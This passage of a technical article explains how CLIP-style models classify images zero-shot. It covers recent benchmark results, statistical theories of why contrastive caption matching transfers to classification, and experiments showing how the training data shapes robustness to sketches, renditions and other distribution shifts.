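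When trained on all the labels, the probe usually scored 10 to 25 points higher than zero-shot CLIP. On ImageNet it reached 85.4%, which was 9.2 points higher. The image embeddings therefore contained the information needed to classify those additional photos, but the class weights made from text did not use it. Zero-shot CLIP came within 3 points of this probe on only five datasets, and both classifiers scored above 90% on all five.

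### Why a name can beat a few examples

The word "van" specifies the concept directly, but a photo labelled "van" may also show snow, a street and a red door, and one photo isn't enough for a classifier to learn which features the label refers to.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an embedding has two coordinates. The first is positive for vans and negative for cars, and the second is positive for snow and negative for dry roads. The only labelled photos are a van in snow, (0.6, 0.8), and a car on a dry road, (−0.6, −0.8). A linear classifier trained on these two weights the coordinates by their difference, (1.2, 1.6). For a new photo of a car in snow, (−0.6, 0.8), its score is

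$$1.2 \times (-0.6) + 1.6 \times 0.8 = 0.56$$

The score is positive, so the probe labels the car a van. Suppose the text vectors for "van" and "car" are (1, 0) and (−1, 0), with no snow component because captions mention vans and cars in all weathers. Their difference is (2, 0), which gives the same image a score of −1.2 and correctly labels it a car. If the user adds a photo of a van on a dry road and one of a car in snow, the snow components cancel and the probe also labels the image correctly. A probe therefore improves with more examples, while the accuracy of classifying by name stays the same.

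An ideal learner would use both the class name and the examples. Radford and colleagues tried to do this by training a probe with a penalty for moving away from the text-generated weights. Tuning often set the penalty so high that the result was just the zero-shot classifier.

OpenAI asked five people to sort 3,669 photos of cats and dogs into 37 breeds. They averaged 54% accuracy with only the breed names and 76% after seeing one photo of each breed, and nearly all of the improvement was on photos they had been unsure about. A second photo per breed made almost no difference. CLIP scored 93.5% from the names alone, but "zero-shot" means something different for CLIP because its training data came from the web, where captioned pet photos are common. The volunteers may never have come across some of the breed names.

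### Accuracy in November 2026

The most recent broad comparison is in Mistral's *Clipstral*. It covers open-weight models but not the embedding services that Google, Cohere and others sell. All models classified images from the same 18 datasets and videos from the same 8 datasets, using the same prompt templates. The table shows eight of the models. TIPSv2 and EmbeddingGemma 2 are from Google and Qwen3-VL-Embedding is from Alibaba.

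| Model | Parameters (billions) | ImageNet | Average, 18 image datasets | Average, 8 video datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perception Encoder G | 2.4 | 85.2% | 81.6% | 55.1% |
| Clipstral | 1.2 | 82.3% | 79.2% | 57.0% |
| MetaCLIP 2 bigG | 3.6 | 83.1% | 79.1% | 49.7% |
| SigLIP 2 g | 1.9 | 84.0% | 78.4% | 50.0% |
| TIPSv2 g | 1.5 | 79.8% | 69.7% | 41.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-Embedding 8B | 8.1 | 79.5% | 72.9% | 61.7% |
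| Qwen3-VL-Embedding 2B | 2.1 | 75.9% | 69.5% | 57.8% |
| EmbeddingGemma 2 | 0.4 | 73.2% | 69.0% | 49.9% |

The largest Perception Encoder's zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet is 85.2%, nine points above CLIP's in 2021. This score almost exactly matches the one CLIP achieved with a probe trained on all of ImageNet's labels. The test procedures differed, so small differences between the two models' scores mean little.

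The averages depend heavily on the choice of datasets. Five of the 18 image datasets are ImageNet or variants of it. Another, PA-100K, covers pedestrians' clothing and other attributes, and its score measures ranking quality instead of the share of correct answers. Without PA-100K, the Perception Encoder's average would be 83.5%.

The same model's accuracy ranges from 98.0% on photos of everyday actions and 97.2% on pet breeds to 77.7% on aircraft variants and 57.2% on guessing the country where a photo was taken. The last figure is still impressive, because the model has to choose among 211 countries. The models differ most on aircraft. TIPSv2 g gets only 10.7% of them right, although it scores 93.3% on pets. A good ImageNet score is therefore a poor guide to accuracy on a specialised subject.

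#### Actions in video

Video results vary even more. The Perception Encoder scores 76.5% on Kinetics-400, where a single frame is often enough to identify the action. MetaCLIP 2 bigG, which was trained only on still images, scores 71.8%, slightly higher than one of the dedicated video models.

Something-Something v2 has classes such as "moving something across a surface until it falls down", which depend on how a scene changes. Clipstral scores highest among the models of up to 4 billion parameters, with 24.9%, and the Perception Encoder gets 10.9%. On EPIC-Kitchens-100, which has first-person kitchen videos with labels such as "squeeze paste", the best of these models gets 13.4%. The much larger Qwen model gets only 29.2% on Something-Something v2 and 15.3% on EPIC-Kitchens-100.

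One cause is that, for the Perception Encoder and the image-only models, the program embeds 16 frames separately and averages the vectors. The average doesn't depend on the order of the frames, so a clip of someone opening a drawer gets the same embedding when played backwards. Clipstral has additional layers that process all the frames together. That isn't enough by itself, because EmbeddingGemma 2 also has an encoder that handles video and scores only 10.1% on Something-Something v2.

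#### Choosing the best of twelve settings

Mistral ran each model at four image sizes, from 224 to 1,036 pixels. At each size it tried three ways of fitting the image: squashing it into a square, cropping the centre or keeping its proportions. The reported score for each dataset is the highest from these twelve combinations. This avoids penalising a model for an unsuitable size, but choosing the best combination requires the test labels, so a user without labels can't do the same.

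Choosing a separate size for each dataset raises the image averages by at most 0.6 points over the best single size for each model. The single-size scores still reflect the choice among three ways of fitting the image, so the full effect of the selection is larger by an unknown amount.

Even 0.6 points can change the order of closely matched models. Clipstral ranks second on images, 0.1 points ahead of MetaCLIP 2 bigG, but comes fourth at 336 pixels. The Perception Encoder's lead is safer because it ranks first at all four sizes.

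A poor choice of image size can lower accuracy far more. The smaller Perception Encoder L averages 78.8% at 336 pixels and 56.6% at 1,036. Clipstral, which Mistral trained on a mixture of sizes, stays between 77.6% and 78.6%.

#### Embedders built from generative models

Qwen3-VL-Embedding and EmbeddingGemma 2 each use a single network to embed both images and text, rather than a pair of separate encoders. Their developers started from generative models, which take images and text as input and output text, and trained them contrastively to produce embeddings. The resulting models can also take an instruction along with the image, such as "Identify the aircraft model shown in the image".

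In this comparison, the Qwen models classify images less accurately than the best dual encoders. The 8-billion-parameter Qwen model averages 8.7 points less than a Perception Encoder less than a third its size. The gap is widest for specialised names. The 2-billion-parameter Qwen model correctly classifies 30.1% of aircraft and 60.7% of flowers, while the Perception Encoder gets 77.7% and 89.9%. On photos of everyday actions, the same Qwen model scores 97.5%, nearly matching the Perception Encoder. The difference in design can't fully explain the gap, because TIPSv2 g also has two separate encoders and averages only 0.2 points more than the smaller Qwen model.

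On video, the smaller Qwen model narrowly beats Clipstral, 57.8% to 57.0%. That lead depends on instructions written for each task. With its default instruction, Qwen's average drops to 54.7% on video and from 69.5% to 65.2% on images. The video lead also comes entirely from HMDB51, a dataset of short action clips, where Qwen is 14 points ahead. Clipstral's average over the other seven video datasets is a point higher than Qwen's.

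## Why matching captions can teach classification

OpenAI trained CLIP without class labels, and its loss doesn't involve classes, so its success at classification needs an explanation. The usual explanation, a statistical one, starts with the score that minimizes the training loss, then adds assumptions under which the highest-scoring text names the right class.

### The ideal score

In training, each image x comes with N captions, and one of them is its own. That caption comes from p(z | x), the distribution of captions that people write for such an image. The others belong to other images, so they come from p(z), the distribution of captions in general. If caption j is the image's own, the probability of drawing this particular set of captions is

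$$p(z_j\mid x)\prod_{i\neq j}p(z_i)=\frac{p(z_j\mid x)}{p(z_j)}\prod_{i}p(z_i)$$

The product on the right is the same for every j, so by Bayes' rule, the probability that caption j belongs to the image is proportional to p(z_j | x) / p(z_j).

Cross-entropy is lowest when the model's probabilities equal the true ones. The model gets its probabilities from a softmax over scores, so the loss for this row is lowest if each score is the logarithm of the ratio. The softmax cancels any added amount that depends only on the image. Down the columns, it cancels only an amount that depends on the caption. A score that is ideal in both directions can differ from the logarithm of the ratio only by a constant:

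$$s^*(x,z)=\log\frac{p(x,z)}{p(x)\,p(z)}+\text{constant}$$

*A Statistical Theory of Contrastive Pre-training and Multimodal Generative AI* (Oko, Lin and colleagues, 2025) traces this result to the 2018 work on InfoNCE. The result holds for any batch of two or more pairs.

The fraction compares how often an image and a caption occur together with how often they would if someone shuffled the captions. It also equals p(x | z) / p(x). Since p(x) is the same for every text, the highest-scoring text is the one under which the photo is most likely, which may not be the most likely text given the photo.

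Take a photo of a whippet, a slender breed of racing dog, with invented figures:

| Caption | Share of captions for such photos | Share of all captions | Ratio | Logarithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "a dog" | 60% | 2% | 30 | 3.4 |
| "a whippet" | 10% | 0.01% | 1,000 | 6.9 |

People caption photos like this one "a dog" six times as often as "a whippet", so a model trained to write captions would tend to write "a dog" too. But people also write "a dog" under many photos of other breeds. This photo is 30 times as likely among photos captioned "a dog" as among photos in general, and 1,000 times as likely among those captioned "a whippet". The ideal score is therefore 3.5 higher for "a whippet". With γ at 100, its maximum in CLIP, a cosine similarity 0.035 higher produces that difference.

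The ideal score does not depend on how common each class is in the user's collection. Suppose a photo scores 6.9 for "whippet" and 5.5 for "greyhound", but the collection has ten greyhounds for every whippet. Bayes' rule adds ln 10, about 2.3, to the greyhound score, raising it to 7.8 and making "greyhound" the better answer. Oko and colleagues include this correction in the classifier they analyse. Ordinary zero-shot classification omits it, which amounts to assuming that all the listed classes are equally common.

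### From captions to classes

The score says how likely a photo is given a caption, and the user wants to know how likely it is given a class c. An average over captions connects the two:

$$\frac{p(x\mid c)}{p(x)}=\sum_z p(z\mid c)\,\frac{p(x\mid z)}{p(x)}$$

Here p(z | c) is the distribution of captions that images of the class would have. A zero-shot classifier replaces this average with a few prompts, often one, and uses the ratio learned in training. This substitution depends on three assumptions.

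The prompts must resemble likely captions for images of the class. "A photo of a whippet" is a plausible caption for a picture of a whippet, but a kennel's registration code is not, even if it identifies the breed.

The caption must also contain all the information the image gives about the class. The exact formula uses p(x | z, c) instead of p(x | z), and the two are equal only if the class tells us nothing more about the image once we know its caption. The caption "my dog in the garden" breaks this assumption because it leaves out the breed, which the photo shows.

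Finally, captions must relate to test images as they did to training images. Test images usually have no captions, so this premise is about the captions they would have had. It is plausible for an ordinary holiday photo, which its owner might have posted on the web with a caption, but it has little meaning for an image unlike anything in the training data.

Theories of contrastive learning from images alone often assumed that the two items in a pair are independent once the class is known. Mehta and Harchaoui consider this unrealistic for captions. A photo of a cat and its caption may both include the sofa the cat is lying on, a match that the label "cat" does not explain.

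### Three sources of error

Mehta and Harchaoui turn the premises into measurable quantities by comparing two ideal predictors. The direct predictor gives the true probability of each class for an image, which is the best that training on labels could achieve. The indirect predictor works out which captions the image would have, then which class each caption suggests according to the user's prompts. The average squared difference between the two predictors' probabilities is at most a constant times the sum of two terms, residual dependence and prompt bias. A model trained on finite data also has estimation error.

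#### Residual dependence

Residual dependence is what an image still says about its class once its caption is known. For a given caption z, Mehta and Harchaoui define it as

$$I(z)=\mathbb{E}\left[\left(\frac{p(x,c\mid z)}{p(x\mid z)\,p(c\mid z)}-1\right)^2\right]$$

where the average runs over images and classes drawn independently of each other from those that go with z. They then average I(z) over captions.

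Suppose a test set has equal numbers of whippets and greyhounds, and every photo shows the breed clearly. Half the captions name the breed and half just read "dog". When the caption names the breed, the photo adds no information about it, so the fraction is 1 and I(z) is 0. When the caption is just "dog", the fraction is 2 for the breed in the photo and 0 for the other, and each case occurs half the time, so I(z) is 1. The average of I(z) over all captions is 0.5.

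For a whippet photo in this test set, the direct predictor gives "whippet" a probability of 100%. The indirect predictor gives it 75%, because half the possible captions identify the breed and the other half leave the probability at 50%, but its label is still right. Vague captions like these lower the model's confidence more than its accuracy, but consistently wrong captions can change the label. If most owners of small greyhounds called them whippets, a model trained on those captions would too, even if the photos clearly showed the difference.

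#### Prompt bias

Prompt bias is the error that arises because the prompts for a class differ from the captions its images would really have. It equals the squared difference between the class probabilities that the prompts imply for a caption and those that hold for that caption in the test set, averaged over captions.

Say a user writes two prompts for each breed, one with its name and one that reads "a dog at the racetrack". Under these prompts, a racetrack caption is equally likely to belong to either breed. If 80% of the photos with that caption show greyhounds, the squared difference is (0.8 − 0.5)², or 0.09. If a third of all captions are of this kind and the difference is zero for the rest, the prompt bias is 0.03.

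Rewriting the prompts can reduce prompt bias but not residual dependence, because no prompt can recover details that people leave out of their captions.

#### Estimation error

Estimation error comes from having a limited number of training pairs and prompts. In one of Mehta and Harchaoui's bounds, the part due to prompts is inversely proportional to the number of prompts. The same bound has a term for the mismatch between the prompts as a whole and the captions in the training data, which more prompts of the same kind would not remove. Mehta and Harchaoui prove these rates for kernel methods, an older family of models that is easier to analyze, and they don't claim that CLIP behaves like one.

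Estimation error also depends on which images the user tests. If no kind of image is more than 20 times as common in the test set as in training, the average squared error on the test set can be up to 20 times as large as on the training distribution.

Zero-shot CLIP was 9.2 percentage points less accurate than a probe trained on the same image embeddings with all of ImageNet's labels. Under the decomposition, captions that leave out distinctions between classes, unsuitable prompts and an imperfectly trained text encoder could each account for part of that gap. We can't tell from the two accuracy figures how much each contributed.

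### Testing the explanation

Mehta and Harchaoui first ran a simulation that let them control residual dependence. Each "image" and each "caption" was a pair of numbers drawn from normal distributions, and there were two classes. They varied how much the caption revealed about the class while keeping the relation between image and class fixed. They then trained small encoders on 10,000 image-caption pairs, some with CLIP's loss and some with the VICReg loss. As residual dependence fell towards zero, both kinds of encoder approached the direct predictor's accuracy, which confirms that the mechanism works in data built to fit the theory.

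#### Real captions as prompts

One test of prompt bias used a collection that pairs ImageNet photos from Flickr with their original captions. It had three tasks of 50 classes each, with 100 captions per class set aside. For each class, some of these captions were drawn at random, and the average of their embeddings was used as the class vector. Captions of real images of the class should have no prompt bias, apart from sampling error.

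With only a few captions per class, averaging them did worse than a standard set of 18 templates such as "a photo of a {label}". At about 10 captions per class it overtook the templates, and accuracy kept rising until about 100. The pool held only 100 captions per class, so it is unknown whether more would have raised accuracy further. The largest gain over the templates was almost 15 percentage points. This pattern fits the theory well. A single caption may mention a beach or a birthday unrelated to the class, and averaging many captions cancels such details. The templates contain no such details, but averaging cannot correct any bias they share.

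This method needs captions sorted by class, which are a kind of labelled data, so it is more useful for measuring prompt bias than for zero-shot classification. The three CLIP models tested were also weak, scoring between 28% and 34% on ImageNet with ordinary prompts. Mehta and Harchaoui chose them because better prompts had helped these models more than they had helped models scoring above 50%. The best models of 2026 score over 80%, so they probably have less to gain.

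#### Descriptions from a language model

When real captions aren't available, a language model can write substitutes. Mehta and Harchaoui, like other researchers before them, took this approach. They had a small Llama 3 model write one-sentence descriptions of the classes in five datasets by asking it questions such as "What does a {label} texture look like?"

On a dataset of 47 textures, the descriptions raised the share of images with the right class among the top five guesses by nearly 20 points for two of the three models, compared with standard templates such as "a photo of a {label} texture". But on 102 kinds of flower, the single template "a photo of a {label}, a type of flower" often beat the descriptions on average. Accuracy stopped improving at about 20 descriptions per class for flowers and 60 for textures.

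One plausible reason is that people who post flower photos tend to name the flower, while few would caption a sponge "a porous texture". Their captions may be closer to a description of a surface full of small holes. However, Mehta and Harchaoui didn't measure prompt bias on these datasets, which would require the missing captions. The theory can explain why one set of prompts works better than another, but users can't tell from it in advance which will.

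### Two other theories

Chen, Deng and colleagues (2023) proved a limit on CLIP's zero-shot error in *Understanding Transferable Representation Learning and Zero-Shot Transfer in CLIP*. They assume that each image shares with its caption one of a fixed number of features, such as "a chair and a table, but no car", and that image and caption are otherwise independent. The classes are these features, and each prompt is a random caption with the right feature. They also assume that there is a scoring function that nearly always gives pairs with matching features a higher score than mismatched pairs, by a margin m, and whose scores vary little among pairs with the same feature.

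They derive an upper bound on the error rate of a model whose loss is close to that function's. Unlike several earlier analyses, theirs doesn't need the batch to become infinitely large. It also covers batches in which two pairs share a feature, so that a caption counted as wrong actually fits the image.

The bound can be too loose to be informative, though. Even with perfect training and no exceptions to the margin, it is never below

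$$\frac{4N e^{-\gamma m}}{\ln 2}$$

where N is the batch size. With CLIP's batch of 32,768, γ = 100 and a margin of 0.1, this comes to 8.6, which says nothing about an error rate that can't exceed 1. With a margin of 0.2, it falls to 0.0004. Mehta and Harchaoui object that the bound grows with the batch size, may stay above zero even after perfect training, and doesn't explicitly depend on the quality of the prompts. Chen and colleagues point out that another factor in the bound shrinks as batches grow, so the net effect of batch size depends on the data.

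Chen and colleagues also compare contrastive training with a simpler method, in which the image encoder predicts the caption's vector and the loss is the squared distance between the two. The best prediction under this loss is an average over all the captions the image might have, including details unrelated to the class. They construct a case where this average retains enough information for a linear probe to classify the images, but zero-shot classification makes errors that further training can't remove. In the same case, training with the contrastive loss can make the zero-shot error as small as desired.

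They also trained a model on about 3 million captioned images using only a loss term that pulls matching pairs together. It scored 10.0% on the ten classes of CIFAR-10, which is chance level, while the contrastive loss gave 63.9%. This supports the theorem less than it seems to, because a linear probe on the first model's embeddings also failed, scoring 14.1%. The model had probably learned to give nearly every input the same vector, which minimizes such a loss. Adding the same term to the contrastive loss raised the average over six datasets from 39.2% to 41.3%.

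#### How much information the embeddings keep

Oko and colleagues describe good encoders in terms of sufficiency, a concept from classical statistics. An image embedding is sufficient if it says as much about the caption as the image itself does. They measure any shortfall as lost information:

$$\text{loss of sufficiency}=\text{MI}(\text{image},\text{caption})-\text{MI}(\text{embedding},\text{caption})$$

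MI stands for mutual information, the average reduction in uncertainty about one thing from knowing the other. A model that reaches the lowest possible contrastive loss preserves all of it. For an imperfect model, Oko and colleagues prove that the mutual information lost is at most the gap between the model's contrastive loss and the minimum, times a factor that approaches 1 as batches grow.

They then show that, in classification, the average divergence between the true class probabilities and the model's is at most the same excess loss plus a term that shrinks as the number of prompts per class increases. The proof assumes that the label depends on the image only through the caption and that the user draws prompts from the real captions of each class. In Mehta and Harchaoui's terms, these assumptions set residual dependence and prompt bias to zero. This proof shows that a low training loss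 leads to accurate classification when the assumptions hold, while Mehta and Harchaoui's theory measures the error that results when they fail. *A Statistical Theory of Contrastive Learning via Approximate Sufficient Statistics* (2025) extends the sufficiency argument to other measures of divergence and other contrastive losses.

Oko and colleagues also ask why a network could learn such encoders from a realistic amount of data. They model an image and its caption as two trees with a common root. The root might stand for "animal", with one tree branching into a face, a body and a collar, and the other into the words of a sentence about a dog. For data of this kind, they prove that transformers can learn the ideal score without the amount of data needed growing unmanageably. But the image and caption are related only through the root, a single variable with a limited number of values, so this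 is a special case of the shared feature in Chen and colleagues' theory. Oko and colleagues acknowledge that the model may not capture the complexity of real images and text.

### Limited dimensions and imperfect training

The main objection to this argument is that no real model computes the ideal score it describes. CLIP has to express the score for any image and text as a dot product of two vectors with 512 to 1,024 numbers each, and its training stops before the loss reaches its minimum.

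*Expressivity In Multimodal Contrastive Learning* (Stuart and Wolf, 2026) answers part of this objection by proving that two separate encoders can approximate practically any joint distribution of images and texts as closely as desired, if the vectors can have as many dimensions as necessary and the model learns its scale γ. If γ were fixed at 1, all scores would lie between −1 and 1, and the ratios for two captions could differ by a factor of at most e², about 7.4, whereas in the whippet example they differ by a factor of 33.

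The guarantee disappears if the number of dimensions is fixed. Stuart and Wolf give an example in which the "image" x and the "text" z are each a single number between −1 and 1, and the logarithm of the ratio is

$$\cos(\pi(x-z))+\cos(2\pi(x-z))$$

Because cos(a − b) = cos a cos b + sin a sin b, this is the dot product of two vectors of four numbers, (cos πx, sin πx, cos 2πx, sin 2πx) and the same functions of z. Encoders with four output dimensions can reproduce it exactly. With three or fewer, the error stays above a fixed minimum, however large the networks are. Stuart and Wolf do not establish how many dimensions real data require for a given accuracy, or whether training finds the good solutions that exist.

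Classification needs much less than the full ideal score, because only the ranking of the listed texts matters. A short list also needs few dimensions. Any table of scores for 37 pet breeds can be written as dot products of vectors with 37 numbers, or slightly more if the vectors must have length 1. CLIP's task is harder because its image vectors must work with every label list a user might write.

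The bound from Oko and colleagues shows that a small excess loss from imperfect training causes limited error when the premises hold. If the sum of the row and column losses is 0.1 above its minimum, with very large batches and many prompts, a standard inequality implies that the probability the model gives a class is wrong by at most 22 percentage points on average. *Statistical Consistency and Generalization of Contrastive Representation Learning* similarly shows that, in search, the ranking of results approaches the best possible one as the contrastive loss approaches its minimum.

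Such a guarantee is hard to apply to an actual model. Nobody knows the minimum loss for web data, because it depends on how much information real images and captions share. The batch-size factor in Oko and colleagues' bound also depends on the largest ratio in the data. With ratios of 1,000 or more, as for the whippet, a batch of 32,768 may be too small to bring that factor near 1.

A low average loss can also hide large errors on rare subjects. If one training pair in 10,000 shows a whippet, and the model's loss on those pairs is 3 higher than it should be, the overall loss rises by only 0.0003. A model can therefore be very close to the minimum loss and still be unable to tell a whippet from a greyhound.

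## How the training data determine what transfers

The theory of zero-shot classification assumes that captions relate to test images in the same way as they did to training images. Researchers can test this assumption with images that differ from the training images in source or style, a difference called a distribution shift. CLIP handled such shifts far better than earlier models, and researchers have since run retraining experiments to find out why.

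### Effective robustness

Several test sets show ImageNet's classes in different images. ImageNetV2 contains new photos gathered in nearly the same way as the originals. ObjectNet shows everyday objects in unusual positions and against random backgrounds. ImageNet-Sketch contains black-and-white sketches, ImageNet-R contains art and other renditions, and ImageNet-A contains photos that a ResNet-50 misclassified. Models trained on ImageNet's labels do much worse on these images. Across seven such test sets, a ResNet-101 made five times as many mistakes as on ImageNet.

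Accuracy on the shifted images is a poor measure of robustness by itself, because a model that does better on ImageNet usually does better on its companions too. Researchers therefore measure how far a model exceeds the accuracy expected of it. Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, define this effective robustness as

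$$\rho=\text{acc}_{\text{shifted}}-\beta(\text{acc}_{\text{ImageNet}})$$

where β is a curve fitted to ordinary ImageNet models. It gives the accuracy on the shifted images that such a model would have, given its score on ImageNet. Most ImageNet models lose about 12 points on ImageNetV2, so one that scores 75% on ImageNet should get about 63%. CLIP models lose only about 6 points. A CLIP model with the same 75% would get 69%, which is an effective robustness of 6 points.

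OpenAI found that zero-shot CLIP closed up to 75% of the gap between accuracy on ImageNet and accuracy under distribution shift. One possible reason is that CLIP was not trained on ImageNet's labels. Suppose most ImageNet photos of a fish species show an angler holding the fish. A classifier trained on those photos can score well by detecting fingers, but it will then fail on photos of the fish in water. A zero-shot classifier cannot learn a pattern that holds only in ImageNet, although it can still learn one that also holds in images from the web.

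OpenAI tested this with the linear probe it had trained on all of ImageNet's labels. The probe scored 9.2 points higher than zero-shot CLIP on ImageNet but slightly lower on average across the shifted sets. It gained noticeably only on ImageNetV2, the set most like the original, and lost 4.7 points on ImageNet-R, 3.8 on ObjectNet, 2.8 on the sketches and 1.9 on ImageNet-A. A model with a higher ImageNet score is expected to do better under shift too, so the probe's effective robustness dropped to about the level of the best earlier ImageNet models. Probes trained on only a few photos per class fell in between, and their effective robustness decreased with each increase in the number of photos.

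The probe used the same image embeddings as the zero-shot classifier, so robust embeddings don't guarantee a robust classifier. But the experiment doesn't show where the robustness came from. CLIP differed from earlier models in several ways at once: its loss, its use of language, and the size and content of its training set.

### Language or data

Fang and colleagues separated these factors. Earlier work had already ruled out training set size by showing that training on a random subset of a dataset lowers a model's accuracy but doesn't change its effective robustness.

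To test the role of language, they needed images with both labels and real captions, so they recovered the original Flickr titles, descriptions and tags for 463,622 of ImageNet's training photos. In 94% of cases, the text contained the class name. They then trained two models with the same image encoder, one on the images and captions with CLIP's loss and the other on the images and labels. On most of the shifted test sets, both kinds of model followed the same trend, far below OpenAI's CLIP. Starting from OpenAI's text encoder, which had been trained on 400 million pairs, raised accuracy but not effective robustness.

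Their second experiment instead removed the language from a dataset that does produce robust models. CLIP trained on 15 million captioned Flickr photos scored 37.9% on ImageNet and averaged 19.9% on the shifted sets. Fang and colleagues trained an image encoder on the same photos without the captions. They then fine-tuned it as an ordinary classifier on the 11% of photos whose title or description named exactly one ImageNet class. This model had no text encoder, yet it scored 35.7% on ImageNet and averaged 18.8% on the shifted sets, with about the same effective robustness as CLIP.

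Prompts and the contrastive loss didn't explain the effect either. In over a hundred trials with different templates and class names, some prompts raised effective robustness, but only by lowering accuracy. Replacing some of the model's answers with random guesses does the same, because random guesses are equally inaccurate on every test set. Several contrastive methods that learn from images alone gave little or no robustness when trained on ImageNet.

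The remaining explanation is the content of the training set. In this account, language matters indirectly, because captions let developers train on a huge variety of images that nobody would have labelled. The evidence is strong for the direction of the effect but weaker for the claim that language adds nothing beyond this, because the models were small and inaccurate. The best model trained on the recovered captions reached only 31.5% on ImageNet. In later experiments, described below, CLIP models did consistently better under distribution shift than classifiers trained on similar mixtures of images.

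### Near-copies of test images

If the web pages that supplied CLIP's training pairs also contained test images, those copies could inflate its accuracy. OpenAI looked for copies in 35 test sets and found none in nine of them. The median overlap was 2.2%. It then compared accuracy on each full test set with accuracy on the images that had no copy in training. The difference was rarely more than 0.1 percentage points, and the largest gain from copies was 0.6 points, on a set of bird photos with 12.1% overlap.

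A copy of a test image in the training set helps only if its caption contains the answer. In Country211, which tests whether a model can name the country where a photo was taken, 21.5% of the images had a copy in the training set, but this raised accuracy by only 0.2 percentage points. Many of the captions didn't mention the location.

The analysis is limited because OpenAI could not check how many copies its detector had missed among 400 million images, and because the overlapping images were sometimes easier or harder to classify than the rest. In one set of video clips, many of the "copies" were black frames between scenes, which no model could classify.

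A training image can also be very similar to a test image without being a copy. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023), in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, measured similarity as the cosine similarity between two images' embeddings from a CLIP model. Sketches whose closest match in LAION-400M, a public set of about 400 million image-text pairs, had a similarity of only 0.38 were classified correctly 35% of the time. Sketches with an almost identical match were classified correctly up to 69% of the time.

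This correlation could have another cause, such as common subjects being both easier to classify and better represented in the training data, so they removed the similar images and trained again. They took a deduplicated version of LAION, with about 200 million image-text pairs, and added ImageNet's training photos. For each sketch in the test set, they found the most similar ImageNet training photo and deleted every LAION image that was more similar to the sketch than that photo was. This removed 8.3 million images and left a training set no closer to the test sketches than ImageNet is.

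Deleting the highly similar images lowered accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch from 50.2% to 44.8%. An ordinary ImageNet model with the same ImageNet score, 68%, would be expected to classify about 14% of the sketches correctly. Effective robustness, the gap between actual and expected accuracy, therefore fell from about 36 points to 31, so the highly similar images accounted for only about a seventh of the original 36 points.

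### Photographs and renditions

Deleting the closest matches to each test sketch leaves millions of other sketches in the training data, so a model trained on what remains is not being tested on a new domain, meaning a group of images that share a style. Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues estimated in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024) that a version of the 2023 training set with matches to six test sets removed still contained at least 11 million renditions, such as sketches, paintings and flat graphics.

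This time they removed the whole domain. They labelled 19,000 LAION images by hand as natural, rendition or ambiguous, and trained classifiers on most of them. They set the thresholds strictly enough that 98% of the images selected for a domain belonged to it. The classifiers selected 57 million natural images and 16 million renditions. They also cleaned the test sets, several of which contained images from the wrong domain. The table compares CLIP models trained on sets of equal size.

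| Training set (57 million images) | Accuracy on natural images | Accuracy on renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Natural images only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| 13 million replaced with renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |
| 16 million replaced with renditions | 38.6% | 42.1% |
| Random sample of LAION | 37.0% | 39.6% |

Accuracy on renditions fell by more than half when the training data contained none. This held for training sets from 4 million to 57 million images, so a larger set of photos is less likely to close the gap. Mayilvahanan and colleagues conclude that web-scale training only appears to produce generalisation to new domains.

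That claim is too strong given their own results. An accuracy of 17.8% is still far above chance on test sets with hundreds of classes, so a model can learn something about drawings from photos alone. They also found that models trained on more photos needed fewer renditions to reach a given accuracy on renditions. And the model trained only on natural images was just as robust as ordinary CLIP on ImageNetV2, ObjectNet and ImageNet-A, which consist of photos. Exposure to renditions explains much of CLIP's success with renditions, but its success with unusual photos must come from something else, probably the variety of photos on the web.

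### New combinations of class and style

The natural-only experiment removed every non-photographic style at once, whereas a real training set usually has many styles but lacks some combinations of class and style. In *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2025) asked whether a model trained on photos of cats and dogs, but on sketches only of cats, can recognise a sketch of a dog.

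Researchers trained small CLIP models from scratch on mixtures of known composition. They started with captioned images, mostly photos, that covered all the classes, and added images from DomainNet, which shows the same classes as clip art, infographics, paintings, sketches and quick drawings. They divided the classes into two groups. Some mixtures included sketches of the first group, and the test always used sketches of the second. The training sets were comparable in size, and the label list contained both groups.

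| Added to the photographs | Accuracy on sketches of the second group |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 19.5% |
| Sketches of the first group | 19.2% |
| Sketches of objects not on the label list | 27.1% |
| Four other styles, no sketches | 30.1% |
| Four other styles and sketches of the first group | 28.1% |
| Four other styles and sketches of objects not on the label list | 36.9% |
| Four other styles and sketches of both groups | 44.3% |

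Adding other styles to the training data helped a great deal with sketches, even though the added styles did not include sketches. A model trained on dogs in photos, paintings and clip art has to learn features common to all three, and these evidently carry over in part to sketches.

Surprisingly, sketches of the first group didn't help, and they slightly lowered accuracy in the more varied mixture. Kempf and colleagues suspected a shortcut. If every sketch in training shows a class from the first group, the model can learn to associate "sketch" with those class names. A sketch of a dog then gets too high a score for "cat", and because "cat" is on the label list, the model may choose it. To test this, they replaced the sketches with ImageNet-Sketch images of objects that weren't on the label list. Accuracy rose by about 8 points in the simple mixture and 9 in the varied one. Training on sketches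 of any object can help a model classify sketches, but the captions can also create a false link between the style and a class.

This result may also help explain the 2023 experiment with near-copies. The training data there lacked the sketches closest to the test images but still included millions of other sketches and many other styles, much like the varied mixtures here. Kempf and colleagues suggest that combining known classes with a known style may have kept accuracy at 44.8%, though they note that other factors could have contributed.

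#### Why quick drawings fail

The method failed almost completely on quick drawings, which are doodles of a few lines. A model trained on doodles of the first group of classes, together with all the other styles, correctly classified 50.7% of new doodles of those classes. It correctly classified only 1.7% of doodles of the second group, which it had not seen as doodles during training.

Kempf and colleagues first suspected the captions. Half of the added images had captions that named the style, such as "a sketch of a dog", which could have led the encoder to place doodles in a separate region. Captions that didn't name the style brought the doodle embeddings closer to those of other images, but accuracy on the second group fell further, to 0.7%.

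They then identified the neurons in the image encoder that most affected the model's output for each class in each style, and the connections between those neurons. These networks overlapped less between doodles and other styles (a similarity of 0.22) than among the other styles (0.27). Activations in the middle layers were also less similar. Their explanation is that the model processes doodles along a partly separate route, which gives the right answer for classes it has trained on but doesn't use what the model learned about dogs from photos and paintings. The explanation fits the failure well, but the difference in similarity is modest, and the researchers didn't test whether making the model share more neurons between doodles and other styles would fix the problem.

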